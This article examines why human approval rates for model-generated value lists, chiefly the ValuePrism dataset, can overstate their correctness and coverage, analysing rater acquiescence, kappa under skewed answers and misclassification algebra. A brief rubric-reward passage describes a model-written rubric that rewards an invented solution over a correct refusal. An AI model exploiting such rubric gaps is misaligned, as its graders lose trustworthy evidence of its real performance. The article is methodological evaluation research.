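# How human approval of model-generated value lists can overstate their validity

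## What a model-generated value list is and how people are asked to approve it

A model-generated value list is a set of values, rights, duties or criteria that a language model has written for a particular situation. Researchers use such lists to train other models and to score their answers. To show that a list is sound, they commonly ask people to review its entries, then report how many entries the people approved.

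In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to build ValuePrism, a large collection of these lists. They illustrate the format with the situation "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". The values listed include honesty, which opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. Each entry has a short explanation. The one for honesty is that someone who values it may do better to tell the truth even if it hurts. They also give economic well-being as an example of a value that has no bearing on the situation.

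A person checking ValuePrism saw the situation, the entry and the explanation, then answered yes or no to the statement that the output was "good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable)". The instructions used a broad sense of "reasonable": raters who disagreed with the explanation were to consider whether someone else could find it reasonable. Another yes-or-no question covered the label "supports" or "opposes", and raters could tick a box below each group of entries and write in anything that was missing.

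An *item* is one entry in a value list, and a *rater* is a person paid or recruited to judge items. The *approval rate* is the share of judgments in which raters mark an item as good, relevant or agreed with. For ValuePrism, all three raters approved 91% of the items they checked.

### Why researchers have models write the lists

The most obvious reason to have a model write the list is cost. The 31,000 situations in ValuePrism came from people who had typed them into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier moral-judgment system. GPT-4 then wrote about seven items for each situation, 218,000 in all, for $1,043.80. Having three raters check a tenth of the items cost $4,680, so checking an item cost about 45 times as much as generating it. Having people write the items would have cost far more still, and Sorensen and colleagues judged it too expensive because the task takes so much thought.

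They also wanted breadth, so their prompt told GPT-4 to list every potentially relevant value that people might hold, including values that conflict. When they compared the results with their own attempts, they found that they could write more accurate lists, but GPT-4 often produced more values. They call this observation anecdotal.

Both reasons rest on a belief that checking is easier than producing. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defends this as a very general principle. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a game they could never play well, and reviewers spend hours judging a paper that took months to write. Leike also notes that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours, and that material built to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary material. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of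 verification and verifier's law*, lists the properties that make a task easy to verify, the first being that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. When these properties are missing, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years.

Checking a value list is only partly easier than writing one. A rater can decide in a few seconds whether honesty bears on a lie, though no answer key exists to settle a dispute. To decide whether the list has left something out, the rater has to think of the missing item, which is the same task as writing the list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about model-written answer keys and test suites in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. A reviewer can see a wrong entry and challenge it, but nothing on the page shows that an entry is missing. When they planted errors in answer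 keys for language models to find, the models caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as omissions. That ratio may not hold for people reviewing moral considerations, but the explanation applies to anyone who reads a finished list.

### Symbolic knowledge distillation

ValuePrism was built with a procedure that predates it. In machine learning, "distillation" means training a small model to imitate a large one. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) transferred the large model's knowledge as text, which people can read and judge. The result is a *distilled dataset*, meaning one written by a large model, usually to train or test another model.

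GPT-3 wrote 165,000 everyday events and then inferences about cause and effect, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million statements, which cost an estimated tenth of a cent each, compared with six cents for human-written ones. Three raters then judged each statement in a sample of 3,000. They accepted 78.5% by majority vote, compared with 86.8% for statements from a human-written collection.

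West and colleagues next collected one judgment on each of 10,000 statements and trained a classifier, the "critic", to predict those judgments. They discarded the statements the critic scored poorly, which left 2.5 million and raised the acceptance rate to 96.4%. Raters accepted 87.5% of the inferences from a much smaller model trained on the filtered text, compared with 73.3% from its teacher model, GPT-3. They describe people's new role as small-scale evaluators "rather than authors".

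Sorensen and colleagues followed the same general method but used people's judgments differently. In the earlier work, the critic learned from people's rejections and removed similar statements, and the acceptance rate could be compared with that of a human-written collection. For ValuePrism, they took the training data directly from GPT-4's output and used the raters' judgments as evidence of its quality. The subject matter also changed, from claims such as "running gets people in shape" to claims such as "respect bears on this situation", and it is much harder to say what would make the second kind false.

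### Four claims that approval is used to support

The first thing a high approval rate might show is that the listed items belong there. The *correctness* of a list is the share of its items that do. *Coverage* is the share of the items that belong which the list actually contains. Machine-learning researchers call these precision and recall. If L is the list and B is the set of items that belong, then

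correctness = |L ∩ B| / |L|  and  coverage = |L ∩ B| / |B|,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and L ∩ B is what the two sets share. Suppose that five considerations bear on the lie to a friend: honesty, the friend's well-being, kindness, trust, and the friend's right to know the truth. A model lists honesty, the friend's well-being, kindness and economic well-being. Three of its four items belong, so correctness is 75%. It has found three of the five that matter, so coverage is 60%. A rater who goes through the list item by item has everything needed to estimate the first figure. The second depends on two considerations that appear nowhere on the form.

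People may also be asked to approve an item's *valence*, meaning whether it supports or opposes the action. An item can belong on the list but have the wrong valence. Kaleido, the smaller model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, listed loyalty for the situation "Gambling with my boss" and labelled it as opposing the gambling, even though its explanation was that an occasional game may show loyalty.

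The most ambitious claim is that a list represents the values people hold. To examine this claim, Sorensen and colleagues ran a separate study that asked 613 raters from varied backgrounds whether they personally agreed with each item. Personal agreement is a stricter standard than reasonableness, since a rater may see why someone would cite a duty to obey the law without feeling bound by it in that case. Even unanimous agreement would not show that the list is complete, because people can share every value on it and still hold others that it lacks.

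### What the lists are used for

Errors in a value list carry over into whatever uses the list. Kaleido learned to judge relevance from pairs of situations and items. An item was labeled relevant if GPT-4 had written it for that situation, and irrelevant if it was borrowed from another one. If GPT-4 overlooked trust when writing about the friend, and trust was then borrowed from another situation, the training data wrongly labeled trust irrelevant to the friend example.

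Lists of criteria also serve as scoring rubrics, in which a grader checks an answer against each criterion. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, with instructions to cover all the important considerations in each. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had 13 models each write rubrics for 500 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria per rubric, weighted from −3 to 3. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI had members of the public write criteria.

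In training, a rubric can become the reward itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y the model's answer, cₖ a criterion, wₖ its weight, and s the score for how well the answer meets it. A consideration missing from the rubric has no term in the sum, so an answer earns nothing for raising it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) lists comprehensive coverage as one of four requirements for a good rubric, along with expert grounding, weighting by importance, and criteria that a grader can apply one at a time.

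Model-written rubrics can omit many of the criteria that people would include. *RubricBench* (2026) compares them with human-written rubrics. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started with high-level criteria that people had chosen. In one case, the request could not be carried out, and the human rubric required an answer to acknowledge this. The model's rubric instead listed implementation details such as particular software libraries, so a correct refusal lost marks for missing code and an invented solution gained marks. Chen and colleagues measured how model-written answer keys affect training. Rewarding models according to such a key lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on a task with an exact set of right answers and by 18.5 points on a synonym task, though they scored the synonym task against an incomplete dictionary.

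### Four reasons for a yes

Reports of approval tend to assume that a rater who says yes has weighed the item against the situation and would have said no if it didn't fit. Such *considered agreement* is some evidence that the item is correct, but a rater can also come to say yes in three other ways.

A rater may sincerely approve a value that is too broad to reject. Respect and well-being are relevant to almost any action that affects another person, so even a careful rater has little reason to reject them. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested the idea that values are beliefs which most people share and rarely question, and found that asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values caused those values to change. A rater's sincere approval may therefore have little reasoning behind it, and it provides very little evidence about whether the value suits this situation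 better than many others.

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of a statement's content. Tired or hurried raters can do this without meaning to mislead. The ValuePrism instructions told raters that it was fine to see no bad examples, since it "might just be the luck of the draw". This is fair to a conscientious rater with a good batch, but it also gives raters one less reason to question a long run of their own yeses.

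The remaining reason is *deference to the source*, in which the rater assumes that whoever or whatever wrote the item is probably right. Psychologists call this *automation bias* when the source is a machine and the rater gives its suggestion more weight than their own check warrants. In a related effect, *anchoring*, a first suggestion influences a later judgment. Anchoring matters most for the box marked "missing", which raters reach after reading the model's answer. Raters also face the difference between recalling and recognising, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates by comparing remembering a name with picking it from a list. For values, the *recognition gap* is the difference between the values people list unaided and the values they endorse when shown them.

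A *foil* helps to tell these reasons apart. It is an item known not to belong, mixed in with the others to see how often raters approve it. If economic well-being is added to the list about the friend, a rater exercising considered judgment should reject it, while an acquiescent one will approve it. The result depends heavily on the choice of foil, since, as Davidson and colleagues observe, "Banana" is far easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". With values, a foil subtle enough to be hard to reject may also be one that somebody could defend.

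Researchers often report agreement between raters as well, usually as *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what the raters' overall rates of yes and no would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 items. If they approved items at random at that rate, they would both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, for 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore 0 if they agree on 82 items and 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, if they agree on 94. West and colleagues used three raters for their commonsense statements and reported a kappa of about 0.41, which is conventionally considered moderate.

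A measurement has *validity* if it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. This is different from agreement and approval. If every rater approved all four items in the earlier list about the friend, the approval rate would be 100% and the raters would agree completely, but correctness would still be 75% and coverage 60%.

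## What the ValuePrism validation studies found

The 91% approval rate for ValuePrism comes from one of four studies in which Sorensen and colleagues asked people to judge the dataset or Kaleido. People answered different questions in the other three studies, and the results were more mixed.

### How the dataset was made

Between 2021 and 2023, visitors to the Delphi demo typed in 1.3 million situations. Sorensen and colleagues used the language model Flan-T5 to remove entries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. Much of what remained was toxic or sexually explicit, so they drew 95% of the final 31,000 situations from the milder entries. Many of the situations are close variants of one another. When the researchers grouped them by similarity, the largest group held 732 versions of stealing bread to relieve hunger.

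GPT-4 generated the entries in ValuePrism from May to July 2023. It received each situation with definitions of a value (a good or ideal that people pursue), a right (a claim that someone has against others) and a duty (an obligation that someone owes to others). For each item, it wrote an explanation of one to three sentences and a valence label of "supports", "opposes" or "either". It could also answer that nothing applied, as it did when asked which rights bear on calling your dad on his birthday. It produced 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties. Only 4,200 of the values are distinct, so each appears in about 23 situations on average.

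GPT-4 often hedged its explanations. For "Using your friend's coupon for a purchase", it listed honesty as a value, labeled the valence "either", and explained that using the coupon may be honest if the friend allowed it and could be dishonest otherwise. A rater would struggle to object to an explanation that covers both possibilities.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a paper on tasks where people's judgments differ, includes an example from ValuePrism in which the right to life supports putting an injured animal out of its misery. One of the paper's tables lists "Support" under the heading "Subjective Label", although GPT-4 produced the valence labels in ValuePrism.

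### The quality study

For the main study, three Mechanical Turk crowdworkers reviewed GPT-4's output for each of about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reprints the form they filled in. Its instructions introduce the items as ones that "make sense to consider" when judging the action, so raters read that the items were relevant before judging their relevance. The instructions also advise raters to go with their instincts if they are unsure.

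Raters marked items as good in 97% of individual judgments, and all three raters approved 91% of the items. They accepted the valence label in 95% of judgments, and all three accepted it for 87% of the items. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence. The quality figures mean that when one rater rejected an item, the other two rarely did.

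Sorensen and colleagues reply that highly skewed data are known to produce low kappa, citing a 2005 paper by J. J. Randolph, and that absolute agreement of 91% and 87% is quite high. The arithmetic supports the first point. If raters say yes 97% of the time, any two of them will agree on about 94% of items by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. A kappa of 0.04 therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. But kappa can still be high when answers are skewed, and it would have been 1 if all three raters had rejected the same 3% of items.

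The researchers also explain that they expected little variation because they had asked raters to assess relevance rather than give their own view of the situation. This reasonably explains the high approval rate, but it also means that the rate reflects a lenient standard.

The raters probably spent little time on each item. The study cost $4,680 for about 9,000 completed forms, or 52 cents a form, and Sorensen and colleagues paid raters an average of at least $15 to $25 an hour. If all the money went to wages, raters spent between 75 and 125 seconds on each form. A typical form had seven items, each with an explanation and two questions, so a rater had roughly 11 to 18 seconds per item. A rater could spot nonsense in that time, but had little time to consider whether a plausible value mattered in the situation described.

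Sorensen and colleagues say that 91% surpasses the typical quality of human-written data. They compare it with earlier datasets, including the commonsense statements that West and colleagues studied. Raters accepted 86.8% of the human-written statements in that study, but they were judging different material by a different standard, and the figure is based on majority votes. No human-written value list was rated on the same form as ValuePrism, so it is hard to know whether 91% is a high score.

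### The agreement study

To study personal agreement, Sorensen and colleagues recruited the 613 raters (612 according to an appendix) in the United States through CloudResearch, which lets researchers select participants by demographic group. They made 31,000 judgments on 683 items from 100 situations, or about 45 per item. The raters read each item with its explanation and said whether they personally agreed with it "as related to the action".

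On average, respondents agreed with the items 81% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 8%, for the statement, in an item about tipping your landlord, that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to those who provide a service. Only 24% accepted respect for nature as a reason not to kill a potato to save a frog, and 24% accepted justice as a reason for Somali pirates to ransom a ship to feed their families.

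A few items had unanimous agreement. One, for "Firing Mike", was a duty to uphold company policies, with the explanation that if Mike had violated them, management should take appropriate action, which "may include firing". This is so conditional that people could accept it whatever they thought about firing Mike. But hedging didn't guarantee approval, since 92% of people rejected the landlord item, which was also hedged.

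Sorensen and colleagues were not surprised that agreement was lower than in the quality study, since personal agreement is the stricter standard. The 81% and 97% figures are therefore compatible, but the 16-point gap is hard to interpret because the raters and the sample of items changed along with the question. Asking the same people both questions about the same items would have shown how much of the gap came from the wording.

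Sorensen and colleagues also conclude from the 81% that most of ValuePrism represents "agreed upon human values", at least in the majority of cases. That reasonably summarizes how these Americans responded to what they were shown. The researchers acknowledge that values may differ in other countries, and they hoped to extend the study abroad.

### Why 0.35% and 30% are not comparable

Participants in both studies were also asked whether anything was missing. Raters in the quality study suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time, while people in the agreement study reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

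In the quality study, the checkbox for missing items was optional. Sorensen and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.35% is a share of situations, forms or checkboxes. If it is a share of forms, it amounts to about 30 out of 9,000. The researchers infer that crowdworkers did not find it easy to think of missing values. That may be true, but raters may also have skipped an optional task at the end of a quick job, and anchoring on GPT-4's list may have made gaps harder to notice.

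In the agreement study, participants saw the full list again on a separate screen and were asked whether they had "any opinions or perspectives related to the action" that the claims had not represented. This is much broader than asking whether a value, right or duty is missing. Someone who thinks the action is plainly wrong has an opinion about it, even if every consideration behind that opinion is already on the list. The participants were also different, since Sorensen and colleagues had recruited them for their varied backgrounds and asked them to think about their own values.

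The way answers were coded also affected the result. Sorensen and colleagues read the answers by hand and counted blanks, "No" and "I agree with it all" as reporting nothing missing. Many of the answers they counted as reporting something missing said only "Yes". Others, such as "do what is correct", did not fit the scheme of values, rights and duties. Sorensen and colleagues see this as a weakness of their framework, because some perspectives don't divide neatly into such items. They don't report how many answers named a specific consideration that GPT-4 had left out, which is the number needed to estimate coverage.

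The 30% therefore overstates the rate of real omissions by an unknown amount. The 0.35% understates it, because it counts only the omissions that raters noticed and chose to report. It is weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete, especially since a more prominent question drew so many more responses.

### Differences between groups

A major purpose of the agreement study was to find out whose values GPT-4 had written down. Sorensen and colleagues ran 32 statistical tests comparing agreement and reports of missing perspectives across groups defined by age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Two tests gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely to (p = 0.029).

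With 32 tests, one or two such results would be expected by chance. Sorensen and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0016. Neither result was significant at that threshold. They concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis of no difference between groups, and said they hoped to run a larger survey.

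This leaves open whether the groups are alike. The breakdown by religion includes two Muslims, three Hindus and seven Jewish participants, and the breakdown by race includes eight Native Americans and two people of Middle Eastern background. With groups this small, only a very large difference could have reached significance. Most of the breakdowns also cover only 468 people, well short of the full sample. Some of the larger groups did differ considerably. The 35 bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 56.5% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the 390 straight participants. That difference could be due to chance, since the table has dozens of groups, but it isn't evidence that the groups are similar.

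Averaging over all the items can also hide disagreement. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of the items they saw and conservatives with 80.0%, but the groups differed widely on some items. For sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals accepted a duty to protect life, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. For "giving people things for free", 8 of 9 conservatives accepted personal responsibility as a consideration, compared with 4 of 16 liberals. Because such differences run in opposite directions, they cancel out in the average. Sorensen and colleagues selected these items as the most divergent of the 683, so chance probably exaggerates the differences. But a test on the averages could not detect this kind of disagreement even if it were common.

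### Comparing whole lists

In the third study, raters compared two whole lists for the same situation, one from GPT-4 and one from another system. They chose which list was more correct, which was more complete and which they preferred overall. Sorensen and colleagues used 200 situations, with two raters for each comparison. They left out the explanations and valence labels so that raters would judge only the items.

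Most of the competing lists came from versions of Kaleido, which generates 100 candidate items and gives each a relevance score. It then goes through them from the highest score to the lowest, discarding any item that scores too low or is worded too much like one it has already kept. Adjusting these cut-offs makes the list longer or shorter. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each system won against GPT-4. Model sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

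| System | Average number of items | Overall preference | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (baseline) | 7.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Kaleido 3B, concise | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| Kaleido 3B, standard | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Kaleido 3B, verbose | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| Kaleido 3B, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Kaleido 11B | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
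| Kaleido 60M | 8.5 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

The three largest versions of Kaleido beat GPT-4 on all three measures. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that training on so much data for one task can make a model a strong specialist, and that the relevance score helps screen out weaker outputs.

The concise version of Kaleido won only 32.4% of comparisons on accuracy, while the verbose version won 69.0%. This is puzzling because the instructions defined the more correct list as the one with fewer mistakes or a higher fraction of relevant items. A longer list has no advantage under that definition, and the concise version should do well because it keeps only the items that Kaleido scores as most relevant. Raters seem to have given credit for length even when asked about errors. Sorensen and colleagues note that the longer lists won on both coverage and accuracy,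 and that earlier work also found that people prefer longer outputs.

Raters did penalise poor lists, even when they were longer. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Kaleido model both wrote longer lists than GPT-4 but clearly lost to it on accuracy.

The relevance filter results show how the two influences can get mixed up. Removing the filter, which is meant to exclude irrelevant items, lowered overall preference from 55.5% to 51.9% but raised the accuracy win rate from 58.9% to 64.3%. It also lengthened the lists from 8.2 items to 11.2. Sorensen and colleagues make the fairer comparison with the verbose version, which keeps the filter and produces lists of nearly the same length. The verbose lists did better by five or six points on every measure, which suggests that the filter helps when length is similar. Each win rate rests on about 400 judgments and has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points,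 so gaps of this size are uncertain, but the gap between the concise and verbose versions is far too large to be chance.

The two raters often disagreed about the same pair of lists, especially on accuracy. Kappa was 0.394 for coverage (which list covered more ground), 0.170 for overall preference and 0.052 for accuracy (which list contained fewer mistakes). On accuracy, they gave the same answer only 45.9% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 43%. Skewed data doesn't explain the low kappa, because raters spread their answers across "System A", "System B" and "about equal". Sorensen and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure, which was higher for accuracy but still low, at 0.257.

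### Relevance scores and human judgments

In the last study, raters judged whether each of 698 items from 100 situations was relevant, had a good explanation and had the correct valence. Sorensen and colleagues repeated this with explanations and valence labels from six systems, using three raters each time.

Raters accepted 94.7% of GPT-4's explanations and 93.1% of its valence labels. The largest Kaleido model did about as well, at 94.8% and 92.6%, but acceptance fell to 75.9% and 72.3% for the smallest. Raters answered the same questions about the same items for each model, so the drop is good evidence that they weren't simply approving everything. But this evidence covers only explanations and valence labels, where a weak model can write something incoherent or choose the wrong label. Because the items didn't vary, the comparison doesn't show whether raters would also reject irrelevant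 values.

Kappa between raters was 0.345 for valence and 0.180 for explanations, but only 0.073 for relevance, even though pairs of raters gave the same answer about relevance 90.3% of the time. The two relevance figures imply that raters marked about 94% of the items as relevant. This skew lowers kappa, as a similar skew did in the quality study.

Because all six systems were tested on the same items, each item received 18 relevance judgments. Sorensen and colleagues compared the share of raters who found an item relevant with the score Kaleido gave it. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on model size. It was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but the scores account for only 6% to 10% of the variation in people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues describe the correlation as evidence that the two are positively related, and say they would like to train future models directly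 on human relevance judgments.

Kaleido's training labels recorded only whether GPT-4 had written an item for a situation, and the ValuePrism documentation states that "was generated" is a proxy for "relevant". Larger models predicted these labels much more accurately, with accuracy rising from 66.0% for the smallest model to 89.1% for the largest. Their correlation with human judgments did not improve, and was 0.28 for the smallest and 0.25 for the largest. A possible reason is that the largest model's scores are overconfident, as Sorensen and colleagues suspect.

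The low correlation may be partly due to the choice of items. The number of items per situation matches GPT-4's usual output, and people considered nearly all of them relevant, which left little variation for the scores to predict. A sample with many clearly irrelevant items would probably have produced a higher correlation.

### Checks that did not depend on approval

Sorensen and colleagues also tested their work against standards that did not depend on raters' approval. In one check, they searched ValuePrism for 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A language model found the 20 closest entries for each right, and the researchers decided by hand whether any of them matched. They found a match for all but one of the rights (97.5%).

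The exception was the article on privacy, family, home, correspondence and reputation. ValuePrism does contain a right to privacy, which GPT-4 listed for the situation of declaring your full income to the tax agency, so the search appears to have missed it. But some of the matches are loose, such as matching the entitlement to an international order in which human rights can be fully realised to "The right to freedom".

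An advantage of this check is that other people wrote the standard long before the dataset existed. It shows that the dataset as a whole names a wide range of rights, but not whether GPT-4 listed a right in the situations where it mattered. The right to a fair trial counts as covered if it appears once among 31,000 situations, even if GPT-4 left it out of every other situation that involves an unfair trial.

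Sorensen and colleagues also checked Kaleido for false balance, meaning contrived reasons for something terrible or against something plainly good. They wrote ten bad situations, such as genocide and neglecting your child, and ten good ones, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido produced no items that supported the bad actions and none that opposed the good ones. They call this limited evidence. Failures would have been easy to recognise because the right answers were known in advance, but several situations had the answer built into their wording, such as "Lying to someone just to hurt them". The test also examined Kaleido's output, not the items GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism.

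Finally, they tested whether Kaleido's lists could predict moral judgments that people had made for other datasets. To turn a list into a verdict on an action, they added up the valences of its items, weighted by relevance:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a).

Here a is the action, v is an item, R is the item's relevance score and V is its valence. If the items strongly support opposing judgements of the action, the verdict is uncertain, and Sorensen and colleagues expected this more often in situations that people find difficult. They used the uncertainty to classify 1,367 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset as ambiguous or unambiguous, and 81% of the classifications were correct. On a second dataset, Social Chemistry, they separated controversial from uncontroversial actions with 70% accuracy. They chose the cut-offs to maximise a measure of performance, so these results may be somewhat better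 than they would be on new data.

The verdicts matched people's judgments 77.9% of the time on the ETHICS dataset, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 51.6%. On Social Chemistry they scored 48.2%, barely above the 46.7% for the most common answer. The people who made these judgments had never seen a list from GPT-4 or Kaleido, so the lists could not have influenced them. But a correct verdict is weak evidence about the individual items, since honesty alone may be enough to condemn a lie even when the list omits trust.

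## What an approval rate can and cannot measure

An approval rate depends both on how good the items are and on how readily raters say yes. Sorensen and colleagues reported 97% approval and 91% unanimity for ValuePrism, but simple algebra shows that these figures are consistent with a wide range of correctness.

### One equation with three unknowns

Let q be the share of items that belong on their lists, s the chance that a rater approves an item that belongs, and f the chance that a rater approves an item that does not. The approval rate A is then

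A = qs + (1 − q)f.

Suppose 80 of the 100 items on a value list belong there, and a rater approves 95% of those 80 and 60% of the other 20. The rater approves 76 items that belong and 12 that don't, so the approval rate is 88% even though only 80% of the items belong.

A study that only collects approvals measures the overall approval rate (A). It doesn't measure the share of items that belong on the list (q), how often people approve items that belong (s), or how often they approve items that don't (f). Many combinations of q, s and f produce the same approval rate. If s and f are both 0.97, for example, approval will be 97% whether all of the items belong or none of them do.

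Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, warn that many published estimates are biased for this reason. The usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for q:

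q = (A − f) / (s − f).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when s equals f, because the denominator is then zero. A test that is equally likely to be positive for sick and healthy people gives no information about how many are sick. Likewise, an approval rate can't show how many items belong if raters are equally likely to approve items that belong and items that don't.

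The chance that an approved item belongs is qs / A. Epidemiologists call this the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* derives it from the same equation. In the example with 100 items, it is 76 / 88, or 86%. An item had an 80% chance of belonging before the rater saw it, so approval raised that chance by only six points.

### Why 91% unanimity adds little to 97% approval

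Unanimous approval by three people can be a less demanding test than it sounds. Three raters who each said yes 97% of the time, regardless of the item, would all approve 91.3% of the items (0.97³ = 0.913), which is almost exactly the rate Sorensen and colleagues reported.

The reported 91% rate of unanimous approval provides no evidence of quality beyond the 97% approval rate, because it is at the bottom of the range that 97% allows. With 97% approval, three raters together make an average of nine rejections per 100 items. If each rejection falls on a different item, the other 91 items have unanimous approval. The highest possible rate is 97%, which would require all three raters to reject the same three items.

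### Two invented worlds with the same results

The table describes two hypothetical cases in which a study like the one for ValuePrism would report nearly identical results. In both, raters judge independently, and the chance that a rater approves an item depends only on whether the item belongs on the list.

| | World 1: almost every item belongs | World 2: 40% of items do not belong |
|---|---|---|
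| Share of items that belong (q) | 99.47% | 60% |
| Chance of approving an item that belongs (s) | 97.25% | 99.8% |
| Chance of approving an item that does not (f) | 50% | 92.8% |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Items that all three raters approve | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 99.7% | 61.7% |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 9% | 96% |

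The approval rates come directly from the equation:

Two different situations can produce the same 97.0% approval rate. In the first, 99.47% of judgments come from a group with an approval rate of 97.25%, and the remaining 0.53% come from a group with a rate of 50%. In the second, 60% come from a group with a rate of 99.8%, and the remaining 40% come from a group with a rate of 92.8%.

For unanimity, each chance of approval is cubed, giving qs³ + (1 − q)f³:

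World 1: 0.9947 × 0.920 + 0.0053 × 0.125 = 0.915 + 0.001 = 0.916
World 2: 0.60 × 0.994 + 0.40 × 0.799 = 0.596 + 0.320 = 0.916.

This is slightly above the 91% unanimity that Sorensen and colleagues reported, but their 97% approval rate is rounded. If the actual rate were 96.8%, unanimity would be about 91%.

Under these assumptions, kappa is

kappa = q(1 − q)(s − f)² / (A(1 − A)).

World 1: 0.00527 × 0.2233 / 0.0291 = 0.04
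World 2: 0.24 × 0.0049 / 0.0291 = 0.04.

Kappa is low in World 1 because there are few bad items for raters to agree about, although they reject half of them. It is also low in World 2, where bad items are common but raters approve them almost as often as good ones. The formula multiplies a term for the mix of items by the squared difference between s and f, so different combinations can produce the same result.

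In World 1, 91% of rejections are mistakes about items that belong, so a researcher would be right to ignore most of them. In World 2, nearly every rejection is correct, but raters reject far too few items. Their approval is also weak evidence in World 2, where it raises the probability that an item belongs only from 60% to 61.7%.

Both worlds are consistent with the published figures, but neither is an estimate of ValuePrism's quality. The true share of items that belong, q, could be close to either figure, between them or outside that range. It also depends on the standard. If an item belongs whenever somebody could reasonably cite it, as the raters' instructions suggested, q may well be very high. World 2 becomes more plausible if an item has to matter in the particular situation, because a rater applying the lenient standard would approve many items that fail the stricter one.

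### Kappa when almost every answer is yes

Sorensen and colleagues attribute their kappa of 0.04 to skewed answers, which leave little room for agreement above chance. Agreement can't fall far below chance either, because two raters who each say yes 97% of the time must agree on at least 94% of items. Vach and Gerke (2023) make the same point in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* with raters who each say yes 90% of the time, for whom the lowest possible agreement is 80%.

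If every item on a list belonged and the few rejections were random slips, kappa would be zero even though the raters had correctly approved almost everything. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes this as a common criticism of kappa. Raters may mark most cases as positive because they correctly recognise that most are, and kappa does not count this as skill.

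But kappa would also be zero if the raters had ignored the items and said yes at random 97% of the time. Because the ratings are so skewed, a low kappa doesn't establish whether the raters were paying attention, and the skew itself is no evidence that they were.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends looking at rejections separately when data are skewed. With 97% approval and a kappa of 0.04, if one rater rejects an item, there is about a 7% chance that another rater also rejects it, compared with 3% if rejections were unrelated. Raters shared some sense of which items were weak, but 93% of the time a second rater approved what the first had rejected. If one rater approves an item, the chance that another also approves it is 97%, almost exactly the overall approval rate.

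#### Measures that stay high under skew

Some researchers respond to the problem by replacing kappa with a measure that stays high when answers are skewed, such as Kilem Gwet's AC1 or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). Both have the same form as kappa but subtract a different amount for chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers, PABAK always subtracts 0.5, while AC1 subtracts 2A(1 − A), which gets smaller as answers become more skewed.

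These measures can make random answers look reliable. Two raters who ignore the items and each say yes 97% of the time will agree on 94.18% of them by chance. Their kappa is zero, but

AC1 = (0.9418 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.94
PABAK = (0.9418 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

Both values count as "almost perfect" on the scale that researchers usually apply to kappa. Vach and Gerke give an even odder case, in which two raters each reject 10% of items but never the same ones. AC1 is 0.76, although this is the lowest agreement possible at those rejection rates. They conclude that the verbal labels for kappa should not be applied to AC1, and describe pressure on researchers to switch from kappa to AC1 as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

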